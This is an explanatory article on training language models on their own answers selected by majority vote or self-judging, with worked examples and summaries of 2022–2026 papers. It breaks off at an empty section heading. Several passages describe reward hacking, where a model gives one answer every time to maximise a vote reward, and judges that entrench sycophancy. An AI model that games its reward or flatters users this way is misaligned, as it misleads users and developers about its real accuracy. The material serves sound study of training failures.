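# Training language models on their own selected answers: how majority voting and self-judging reinforce errors and bias

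## How a language model is trained on its own answers

Self-training means training a model on its own outputs. In ordinary supervised training, people write or check the answers that a language model learns to produce. In self-training, the model writes several answers to each question, an automatic rule selects some of them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make similar answers more likely. Before large language models existed, researchers ran an image classifier on unlabelled pictures, then trained it further on those pictures, using its guesses as labels.

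The rule for selecting answers usually doesn't use known correct answers. It may select the answer the model gives most often or the one the model rates highest, and either can be wrong. Self-training can therefore improve a model or entrench its mistakes, depending largely on how often wrong answers are selected and how strongly training reinforces them.

Developers accept this risk because checked answers are expensive and sometimes don't exist. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) note that expert labour is limited, and that once a model is about as good as the people grading it, their grades may no longer be very informative. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more ordinary case, in which a developer wants to adapt a model to a new or specialised domain and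 has plenty of questions from it, but has neither labelled answers nor a reliable verifier (a program, such as a test suite, that checks answers automatically).

### The loop, with one example

A question in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the training loop. A family orders an appetizer for 10 dollars and four main dishes at 20 dollars each, then tips 20% of the total. The correct amount spent is 108 dollars. One of the solutions in the paper calculates the tip on the main dishes alone, leaves the appetizer out of the total, and gets 96 dollars.

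Suppose a model answers this question eight times. Language models choose each word partly at random (a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is), so the eight solutions differ. Five of them give 96 as the final answer and three give 108.

The next step is to choose. If somebody outside the model has supplied the correct answer, or gold label, the program compares each solution with 108 and keeps three. In self-training nobody has, so the program needs a pseudo-label, meaning an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. The simplest way to get one is a majority vote, which takes the most frequent final answer among the samples. Here the vote picks 96. Its majority share, the fraction of samples giving the winning answer, is five eighths, or 62.5%. ("Majority" is loose usage, since the most frequent answer wins even with a share far below half.)

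Voting requires answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two good translations of a sentence are rarely identical, so counting matching answers doesn't help. For tasks like translation, developers often use a judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. A model that judges its own answers during training is called a self-judge, as in the 2024 method *Self-Rewarding Language Models*.

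The last step is to update the model, and three methods recur in the research. In supervised fine-tuning, the training algorithm raises the probability of the chosen solutions, word by word. For the restaurant question, this method would train the model on the five solutions that reach 96 and discard the three correct ones.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, works on pairs. Each pair has a preferred answer $a^w$ and a dispreferred answer $a^l$ to the same question $x$, and training minimises

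$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l|x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly the model is kept close to the reference copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the dispreferred one. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, ScPO, that builds its pairs by vote, with the most-voted answer as the preferred one and the least-voted as the dispreferred one. In the example, a solution reaching 96 is preferred to a solution reaching 108.

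Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning: the model produces answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. What distinguishes GRPO is that it grades each answer against the others in its group. With $G$ samples and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the advantage of sample $i$ as

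$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average of the group's rewards and $s_r$ is their standard deviation. A positive advantage pushes the probability of that sample up, and a negative one pushes it down. (Full implementations also limit the size of each update and usually penalise drift from a reference model.)

With a majority-vote reward, every sample that matches the pseudo-label gets 1 and every other sample gets 0. The mean reward in the example is 5/8, or 0.625. Before division by the standard deviation, each wrong solution has an advantage of 1 − 0.625 = +0.375 and each right solution has 0 − 0.625 = −0.625. The standard deviation is about 0.48, so the final values are roughly +0.77 and −1.29. If the label had been the correct answer, 108, all eight advantages would have had the opposite sign. The mean would have been 0.375, and before the division each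 right solution would have had an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375.

The updated model then writes the next batch of answers, and 96 will probably take a larger share of the vote because it is now more likely. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this failure, in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and gains votes over successive rounds. Lock-in occurs once all eight samples give 96. Every reward then equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing more from the question. The rewards and advantages would be the same if all eight samples gave 108, so they don't show whether the model has settled on the right answer.

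An evaluator needs correct answers to see the difference, and two measures are standard. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sample is right. Evaluators usually estimate it by averaging over several samples, and for the restaurant question it is 3/8, or 37.5%. Maj@k scores only the majority answer among k samples, so maj@8 is 0 for this question. Averaged over a whole test, maj@k is often well above pass@1, which makes voting attractive as a source of labels.

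Training on any imperfect reward can also lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to produce outputs that score well but are not what the developer wanted. Yang, Fu and colleagues note that scores from learned reward models and language-model judges are still proxies for the intended goal. A majority vote is also a proxy, and a model can get the highest possible score by always giving the same answer. This is one way that accuracy can collapse, as it does in some training runs.

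### From voting to training on votes

Majority voting began as a way of answering questions, without any training. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues had models write out their reasoning 40 times per question and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The three other model families also improved, though the smallest model only went from 4.1% to 7.3%.

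They explained this with the hypothesis that different sound lines of reasoning should lead to the one correct answer, while faulty ones should lead to different wrong answers. If so, the vote can be right even when most samples are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. The correct answer still wins as long as the other 70% of samples are scattered over many answers. The restaurant example breaks this assumption because forgetting the appetizer is an easy mistake, and the several samples that make it all answer 96.

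Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the solution. This made almost no difference (74.1% with weighting, after adjusting for length, and 74.4% without), because the model gave similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. For that model, the vote count therefore provided information that the probability of any single solution did not.

Huang and colleagues used majority voting to create training data later the same year. They sampled 32 solutions per training question from PaLM-540B, kept every solution that reached the majority answer, rewrote each in four formats, and fine-tuned the model on them. They used no correct answers, unlike STaR, another 2022 method, which gives the model the correct answer as a hint when its own attempt fails. Measured with majority voting both before and after training, accuracy rose on all six datasets,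 by 1.1 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, to 7.7 points on GSM8K (from 74.4% to 82.1%). It also rose on six other datasets that were not used in training.

Training raised the model's single-answer accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 73.5%, almost exactly the accuracy that majority voting had reached before training. So a good part of the gain comes from the model now giving on a single try the answer it used to give most often. This is sharpening, the concentration of probability on answers that the model already favours. The best sampling temperature also rose from 0.7 to 1.2 after training, another sign of sharpening, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a narrower spread of outputs. Sharpening can't be the only effect of training, because accuracy with majority voting also improved.

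Huang and colleagues acknowledged that the majority answer is "not necessarily a correct answer", but argued that wrong majorities tend to be small. On the GSM8K training questions, answers with a larger majority share were more often correct, so a wrong pseudo-label usually added fewer solutions to the training set. This is a reasonable argument about averages, and the results support it for this model and these datasets. But when most samples for a question share the same error, many wrong solutions still enter the training set.

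### Test-time reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues took the vote once, with the original model, and trained on the result. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning and takes a new vote on fresh samples for each update, so the labels change as the model does. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the method trains on the test questions themselves, with the answers withheld. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions, and the majority answer becomes the pseudo-label. A GRPO update then uses 32 of these solutions, with a reward of 1 for those that match the pseudo-label and 0 for the rest. Zuo and colleagues ran 10 passes over MATH-500 (500 competition-style problems) and, using problems from two American mathematics competitions, 30 over AMC and 80 over the small AIME 2024 set.

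The table shows pass@1, in percent, for four of their models before and after training. GPQA is a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
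| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

These are large gains for a method that uses no correct answers as labels. On MATH-500, the learning curve of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was close to that of a comparison run trained on the same questions with their correct answers. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, surpassed its original majority vote, ending its AMC training with an average single-sample accuracy more than 20 points above its initial maj@16. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the majority-vote labels, which improve as the model improves.

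Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish solutions and state an answer, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, the 1.5B model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the middling ones, which would be odd if difficulty were the obstacle. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (word fragments) under a cap of 3,072, so many were presumably cut off before stating an answer. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and accuracy was 71.2%. The gain was smaller on the hardest problems, at 16.8 points compared with 45.4 on the easiest.

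At the start of training with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels chosen by majority vote were correct, but 92% of the individual rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call the reason a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers were so scattered that its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its outputs. Even when the pseudo-label was wrong, most wrong answers therefore differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0.

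The restaurant question supports this argument but also shows its limit. Suppose the eight samples had been two answers of 96, one of 108 and five other wrong numbers, all different. The vote still picks 96, but now five of the eight rewards are right, where none were before. The two samples that earn a reward are both wrong, however, and the division in GRPO magnifies their effect. Each gets an advantage of about +1.73, compared with +0.77 when five of eight agreed. Most of the rewards can therefore be right while training still pushes the model strongly towards a wrong answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that rewarding the winner of a weak vote can amplify noise.

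### Self-generated data in published training pipelines

Developers report using self-judging on large models, in combination with outside information. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model series, describes training a set of specialist models by reinforcement learning with GRPO. For tasks whose answers are hard to verify, the developers dropped the separate reward model, which is conventionally trained on many human ratings. Instead, the model being trained scores its own attempts against rubrics (written marking criteria), and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. The developers still use some human annotation, which they describe as "minimal".

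The final DeepSeek-V4 models also learn from text they generate themselves, but the training signal in that stage comes from the probabilities that more than ten specialist models assign to each next token. A pipeline can therefore use a lot of self-generated text without relying on the model to determine which outputs are good.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) divides the judging of a coding agent's work between software tests and the agent's own model. The tests decide whether a fix is correct, and the model then compares pairs of successful attempts to decide which shows better debugging and editing. The model therefore can't count a failed fix as successful. To check its judgements, the researchers compared them with those of a separate model, Kimi K2.5, on 200 pairs every ten training steps. Agreement was generally around 0.6 to 0.7 in macro F1, where 1 is perfect. Later in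 training it fell somewhat, although the agent's performance kept improving.

Some 2026 research still uses pure majority voting. *PaceReasoner* (2026), a method for teaching models to answer briefly after long reasoning, samples 15 responses per question and uses the most common final answer as the pseudo-label. It gives the label less weight when the vote is weak, and none when the two leading answers tie. In the restaurant example, training would still push the model towards 96, but less strongly.

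## Mathematical analyses of voting and judging

The restaurant example followed a single update, which made the wrong answer, 96, more likely. Several papers from 2024 to 2026 work out mathematically what happens over many updates. Their models of training are much simpler than real training. Most treat one question at a time, and some allow only two possible answers. These simplifications let them derive exact conditions for when the favoured answer takes over and when selection by a judge makes a language model better or worse.

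### How voting multiplies the odds of the majority answer

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse the majority-vote reward used in TTRL. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and "unsupervised" means that nobody supplies correct answers.) They start from the usual objective for reinforcement learning on a language model, which is to find the model $\pi$ that maximises

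$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ over the solutions $y$ that the model writes for question $x$. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective has a known form:

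$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

A majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0. The formula therefore multiplies the probability of every solution that reaches the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the others alone, and then rescales. If $p$ is the total probability of the majority answer before the step, its probability afterwards is

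$$p^* = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, $p/(1-p)$, because each optimal step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 2.72. A majority share of 0.40 has odds of 0.67. One step raises the odds to 1.81, a share of 0.64, and two more steps raise the share to 0.83 and then 0.93. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, and a single optimal step would take the share from 0.40 to above 0.9999.

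The correct answer appears nowhere in this calculation. The numbers are the same whether the majority answer is 96 or 108.

The compounding depends on the choice of reference model. He et al. use the latest version of the model as the reference at each step, so the factor applies again every time. If the reference were always the original model, and the majority answer stayed the same, the optimum would remain at 0.64 however long training continued. A strong enough penalty for drifting from a fixed starting point can therefore limit sharpening in principle.

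Training steps in practice are also much smaller than optimal ones. After each vote, training usually makes one gradient update (a small parameter change in the direction that raises the reward), which covers only part of the distance from $p$ to $p^*$. If an update covers a tenth of the distance, a share of 0.40 rises to 0.42 instead of 0.64.

He and colleagues prove that the probability of the majority answer still converges to 1 when training takes small steps. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes during training and that every update makes some minimum amount of progress towards the optimum. In the limit, the model can still write varied solutions, in the same relative proportions as at the start, but all of them reach the majority answer.

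Convergence is geometric, so late in training the probability left for all other answers shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. The theorem gives this factor as $e^{-1/\beta}$, or 0.37 when $\beta = 1$, but the proof supports that figure only if every update reaches the optimum. If each update covers a tenth of the distance to the optimum, the factor is about 0.94, and training still converges, but far more slowly.

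He and colleagues' analysis depends mainly on the assumption that the majority answer never changes. They argue that with enough samples, the vote picks the model's most probable answer, and training then makes that answer more probable, so it wins the next vote too. They checked this on four MATH-500 problems, training on each one separately for 50 steps with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose at each of the first ten steps on every problem. On one problem, the share grew from 6.6% to 18% by step 10, 80% by step 20 and 99% by step 50.

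Four problems is a small sample, and 1,024 is an unusually large number of votes. TTRL takes 64 votes per question, and other methods take 8 or 16. With so few votes, the model's second most likely answer can win by chance if it is almost as likely as the first.

### Two sources of error in a vote

A majority vote can give a wrong label because the model's most probable answer is wrong, or because an unlucky sample fails to reflect the model's most probable answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates these two errors for a question with only two possible answers. Let $V$ be the chance that the vote on $m$ samples disagrees with the underlying majority, meaning the answer that would win with unlimited samples. Then

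$$P(\text{wrong label}) = \begin{cases} V & \text{if the underlying majority is right} \\ 1 - V & \text{if the underlying majority is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Sampling noise is harmful in the first case. In the second, it is the only way to get a correct label.

More votes reduce the noise very quickly. If $\rho$ is the probability that one sample is right, and samples are independent, a standard inequality gives

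$$V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and the wrong one has 0.7. A single sample gives a wrong label 70% of the time. A vote among five samples is wrong 84% of the time, and a vote among fifteen is wrong 95% of the time. With 64 votes, the inequality gives $V \le e^{-5.12} \approx 0.006$, so the label is wrong at least 99.4% of the time. If the two probabilities were swapped, the label would be right at least 99.4% of the time, so more votes make the label more consistent whether it is right or wrong.

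Over a whole set of questions, the share of wrong labels therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's underlying majority is wrong, and taking more samples per question can't lower that limit. The paper also derives an upper bound on the error of a model trained on these labels with a preference loss such as DPO. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of training questions grows, but the part due to wrong majorities does not. Because this is only an upper bound, the trained model may do much better, as many TTRL runs have.

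The two-answer assumption tends to understate how well voting works, because it requires all the wrong samples to agree. With more possibilities, voting tends to pick the right answer if it is more probable than the most common wrong one. The two-answer assumption fits multiple-choice questions with one tempting wrong option, or arithmetic problems with an easy mistake like the forgotten appetizer. The independence assumption is less of a concern, since the program draws the samples separately from the same model.

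The votes alone don't show whether a decisive majority is right. A large majority share shows only that another vote would probably give the same result. In one of the paper's runs, on AIME 2025, the average majority share rose towards 100% while almost all the labels were wrong.

### How sampling noise decides between two close answers

The theorem of He and colleagues applies when one answer is clearly ahead. If the two leading answers are nearly tied, the majority can change several times before one of them takes over. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate each answer's probability of winning.

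The questions have single-token answers, such as the letters of a multiple-choice test. The model gives each letter a score, called a logit, which a standard function turns into a probability. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a gap of zero means the two letters are equally likely. At each training step, the model samples a small group of answers, and rewarding the most frequent letter raises its logit.

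Suppose B is slightly ahead of D. In a group of eight samples, D will often win the vote by chance, and the update then shifts the model towards D. Early in training, these random shifts are large compared with B's lead. Once one letter has a clear lead, it wins most votes, each win extends the lead, and a few chance losses no longer matter. Noise in the first few votes therefore affects the outcome far more than later noise.

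In the simplest version of their model, in which every answer has its own separate logit, the result is

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx \Phi^{c}\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar{\sigma}\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

$\zeta_0$ is the initial gap, $\eta$ is the effective size of a training step, and $\bar{\sigma}$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes, with early noise weighted most heavily. $\Phi^{c}(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. With no initial gap, the runner-up wins half the time. It wins 16% of the time if the gap equals the noise, $\bar{\sigma}\sqrt{\eta}$, and about 2% of the time if the gap is twice the noise.

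Hwang and colleagues illustrate this by simulating a question with ten options, two of them close, and groups of eight samples. The runner-up won 30% of the runs, as the formula predicts. In 90% of the runs, the last change of leader came long before the typical lock-in time. The formula also implies that smaller steps favour the initial leader. Cutting the step size to a quarter would double the ratio in the formula and reduce the runner-up's chance in this example from 30% to about 15%. As steps become very small, the initial leader always wins, which is the situation He and colleagues assume.

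A win for the runner-up can be good or bad. For one model that Hwang and colleagues tested, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of 500 questions. On those questions, noise gives the right answer a chance to win that it would not otherwise have.

The simple formula works poorly for an actual neural network because the logits all depend on the same parameters, so an update that lowers one letter's logit also moves the others. Letters that are far behind keep losing votes, and training keeps lowering their logits. If those updates also lower B more than D, D can be the likely winner even though B starts ahead. Smaller steps reduce the noise but not this steady push against B. To fit the results of real training, the simple formula needed step sizes 12 to 40 times the true ones.

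Hwang and colleagues therefore directly measured how much an update to each letter's logit would move every other letter's logit, and collected the results in a table called a kernel. They then simulated the votes 2,000 times for each planned training run, keeping the kernel fixed at its starting value, and recorded the predictions before training began.

The test used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. It covered three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 500 questions for each and almost 13,000 runs in total. Each run trained a model on a single question until one answer letter reached a probability of 95%, which counted as lock-in.

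The researchers scored the predictions on runs whose outcome was in doubt beforehand. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. The simulation scored between 0.117 and 0.159 across the main groups of runs, which was 0.057 to 0.084 better than a logistic regression on the starting gap, the highest starting probability and the spread of the starting probabilities. The regression had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to the outcomes of these same runs, but it did not use any information about the kernel. A formula that corrects the simple law for the drag from trailing answers scored within about 0.002 of the simulation on runs where a check before training showed that no third letter was likely to catch up.

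This is good evidence that the start of training largely determines which answer the model settles on for a question. The exact probabilities are less reliable. They were somewhat too extreme for the two small models and not extreme enough for the 7B model, and Hwang and colleagues don't claim they are well calibrated.

Lock-in also never reversed in a separate set of runs, which trained several questions together for 300 steps. A letter reached 95% on 1,792 questions, and no other letter later overtook it on any of them.

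It is unclear how much of this applies to models that reason at length. The answers here are single letters, the models are small, and training omits the limits on update size and the penalties for drift that full implementations often include. A long solution can also change in ways that a choice among ten letters can't, such as becoming short enough to finish.

### When a judge's scores improve a model

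Unlike a majority vote, a judge can pick a minority answer. In the restaurant example, a good judge could notice the forgotten appetizer and choose one of the three solutions that reach 108. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap, which measures how much such judging helps.

Let $J(f)$ be the average accuracy of a model $f$. A judge scores the model's outputs, and a rule turns each score into a weight $w$. The rule may, for example, keep every solution that scores above a threshold ($w = 1$) and drop the rest ($w = 0$). If $f[w]$ is the model's output after this reweighting, then

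$$\text{gap} = J(f[w]) - J(f)$$

Three of the eight restaurant solutions are right, an accuracy of 37.5%. If the judge keeps four solutions and three of them are right, their accuracy is 75% and the gap is +37.5 points. If only one of the four is right, their accuracy is 25% and the gap is −12.5 points. A majority vote, treated as a judge, keeps the five solutions that reach 96, which are all wrong, so their accuracy is zero and the gap is −37.5 points.

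For a single question, a little algebra gives

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where $u$ is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when high weights tend to go with right solutions. The judge therefore doesn't need to be accurate in any absolute sense. It can give every solution a score of 8 or above, and the gap will still be positive as long as right solutions tend to get more weight than wrong ones. A judge that scores right and wrong solutions alike has a gap of zero.

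Song and colleagues list three requirements for self-training to raise accuracy. The model's outputs must vary in quality, because identical answers leave nothing to select, and the gap must be positive. Training must also reproduce the reweighted outputs faithfully, so that the gain is at least the gap minus whatever the update loses.

Measuring the gap before any training also removes a common source of confusion. When Qwen-1.5 models were trained repeatedly, the 7B and 14B versions gained more in the first round than the gap could account for. The extra gain came from learning the required answer format, so simply comparing accuracy before and after training would have exaggerated the benefit of judging.

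The main measurements used 128 sampled solutions per question, and models judged each solution once. All the models were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. On two sets of mathematics questions, the gap was zero or negative for very small models, such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B, with nearly every judging method. Larger models usually had a positive gap when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. As a share of the remaining room for improvement, the gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model.

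Larger models did not have a substantial gap on every task. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of questions correctly, but its gap was below one point, like those of the smaller Qwen-2 models. This makes sense, because a model that doesn't know a fact has little basis for recognising it. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve, the 72B model solved 9% unaided and had a gap of 17 points. Smaller Qwen-2 models had almost no gap, probably because they couldn't reliably check a grid.

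These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes at which a gap appears are probably out of date, but the way the gap changed with repetition may hold for longer. When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of judging and training on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7B to 72B. The chance that at least one of many samples was right also fell, which suggests that the models stopped giving correct answers that had been rare. Song and colleagues propose that the models settle on wrong answers because the judge fails to recognise these rare correct ones.

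### Sharpening towards the most probable response

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, treat self-training as a way of making a model's existing knowledge easier to reach. A model can hold information that lets it recognise a good solution while rarely producing one, and training can make that solution its usual output. This reconciles a positive gap with a basic result of information theory, that processing data can't add information about the world, because self-training can improve the model's outputs without adding any.

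A self-reward is any score that a model computes for its own outputs, and a sharpened model mostly gives the output with the highest self-reward. The theorems about sharpening use the simplest self-reward, the probability that the original model assigns to the complete response, so the target $y^*(x)$ is the single most probable response to the question $x$. A model counts as sharpened if it gives $y^*(x)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ on all but a small fraction $\epsilon$ of questions.

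This target can differ from the majority answer. Suppose the most probable single solution to the restaurant question has a probability of 4% and reaches 108, while hundreds of less probable solutions reach 96 and have a combined probability of 60%. Sharpening towards the most probable response would favour 108, but majority voting would favour 96. The two methods therefore don't always reinforce the same mistakes.

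The cost of sharpening depends on how often the original model produces its own most probable response. Huang, Block and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)|x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model. If the model writes its most probable response once in 100 attempts, it takes about 100 samples to see it once, and the coefficient is 100. Hard questions dominate the average. If the probability is 1/2 on half of the questions and 1/1,000 on the other half, the coefficient is 501.

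They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. They also prove that a simple method comes close to this limit. It samples many responses per question, keeps the most probable one, and fine-tunes the model on these. The guarantee assumes that the fine-tuned model is flexible enough to imitate the selected responses. The model only needs to give the favoured response a probability above one half, because choosing the most probable token at every step is then certain to produce it.

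These results all concern the response the model favours, and none guarantees that this response is correct. Huang, Block and colleagues call its usefulness a "tacit assumption" and offer some evidence for it. Choosing the most probable of 50 responses often beat ordinary token-by-token selection across seven models and six tasks. For one model, Phi-3.5-Mini, correct solutions to competition problems had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones. But in the 2022 experiments on self-consistency, PaLM assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. The assumption needs checking for each model and task, which requires at least some known correct answers.

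### Choosing the top-scored answer

Selection can change properties other than accuracy. A judge may favour answers that flatter the user, run long or exploit a loophole. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives a condition for when choosing the top-scored answer makes any such fault more common.

Suppose a model writes $k$ independent answers to a question and a program keeps the one that a scoring rule rates highest. If answers with higher scores are at least as likely to have a given fault as answers with lower scores, the selected answer is at least as likely to have the fault as a random answer, and increasing $k$ never makes the fault less likely. If answers with higher scores are no more likely to have the fault, neither selection nor a larger $k$ makes the fault more likely.

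The proof first shows that the highest of $k$ scores tends to be higher than a single score, because the probability that all $k$ fall below a threshold is the probability for one score raised to the power $k$. If the fault is more likely at higher scores, choosing the highest-scoring answer therefore makes the fault more likely. The increase is strict only if the chance of the fault rises somewhere in the range of scores; otherwise, selection leaves that chance unchanged.

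For example, suppose 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic, meaning they agree with the user even when the user is wrong, and the program picks the best of four answers.

| Judge's behaviour | Sycophantic share of selected answers |
|---|---|
| Always prefers a sycophantic answer | 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% |
| Scores both kinds alike | 30% |
| Always rejects a sycophantic answer if it can | 0.3⁴ ≈ 1% |

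The selected answer is sycophantic in the first case if any of the four candidates is, and in the last case only if all four are.

Real judges are less extreme. Suppose a judge can give only a high or a low score, and gives the high score to 60% of sycophantic answers and 40% of the others. If 30% of the model's answers are sycophantic, 39% of the high-scoring ones are. Best-of-four selection then raises the sycophantic share from 30% to about 38%, and adding more candidates cannot raise it above 39%. A mild bias in the judge therefore has a limited effect in one round.

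Repeated rounds can remove that limit. If the model learns to reproduce the selected answers exactly, the same judge chooses from a set with more faulty answers in the next round. With the judge that always prefers sycophancy, a second round would raise the share of sycophantic answers from 76% to 99.7%. Majority voting compounds in the same way, because the winner of one vote starts the next with more support. The calculation assumes that the judge doesn't change, but in self-training the judge is often the same model, so its preferences may shift along with its answers, in either direction.

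Africa and Mani proved the proposition as a general condition, but it doesn't show that judges usually favour faulty answers. In their experiments on models trained to misbehave, answers with different scores were mostly about equally likely to be faulty, so selection could not explain most of the changes they saw.

### Questions that share parameters

Most of these results also assume that the model trains on each question alone. This leaves out one of the main effects of training, since an update for one question changes the parameters the model uses to answer all the others.

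The theorem of He and colleagues implies that every question ends on its initial majority answer, so single-sample accuracy would rise to the model's initial majority-vote accuracy and stop there. Some models have gone well above that level, including Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in the original TTRL experiments. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that, with a modified form of preference training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct kept or recovered about 90% of the MATH-500 problems that its initial majority vote had solved, lost the rest, and solved some that the vote had got wrong. Neither the losses nor the new solutions would occur if every question kept its initial majority answer.

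He and colleagues directly tested how training on one question affects the answer to another. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of using a vote. On 22 of the problems, training only strengthened the model's initial answer, right or wrong. On two, the answer changed from wrong to right, and on one, from right to wrong. They then trained the model on six other problems, again one at a time, for which the highest-reward solution was usually wrong, and checked its answers to the two problems that had earlier changed from wrong to right. Both answers became right again, even though the model was training on different problems and mostly on wrong solutions.

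This shows that training on a question with a bad label can improve the model's answers to another question, perhaps because it also strengthens habits that both questions need. The result doesn't show how often that happens. The model was already known to do better on the two test problems when it became more confident, so they were favourable cases.

Hwang and colleagues included the influence of questions on one another in their model of voting by measuring how an update for each question would change the answers to the others. They trained on 448 sets of 2 to 64 questions with shared parameters. In sets of 64, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of questions. Their model predicted 67%, compared with the 83% expected if each question had been trained alone. Much of the influence seems to involve the answer letters themselves, because the changes in how often each letter won had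 a correlation of 0.97 with the predictions.

In the extended model, outcomes across a set of questions are also linked, which weakens predictions made one question at a time. Questions whose answers become fixed early keep pushing undecided ones towards those answers, which depend partly on chance. The full simulation accounts for this link, but the short formula for the probability of each winner does not, so its probabilities become overconfident as the set grows. If wrong labels instead push the shared parameters in different directions, much of their influence can cancel out.

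## Training runs that compare majority votes with correct answers

The mathematics predicts that training on majority votes will strengthen the leading answer to each question, but not whether a model's overall accuracy will rise or fall. To find out, several groups have trained two copies of one model on the same questions, one with majority-vote labels and the other with correct answers. Only the labels differ, so a large difference between the copies must come from them. Early in training, the two copies are usually about equally accurate. In longer runs on large, difficult sets of questions, the accuracy of the copy trained on votes often collapses.

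### Early gains and later collapse

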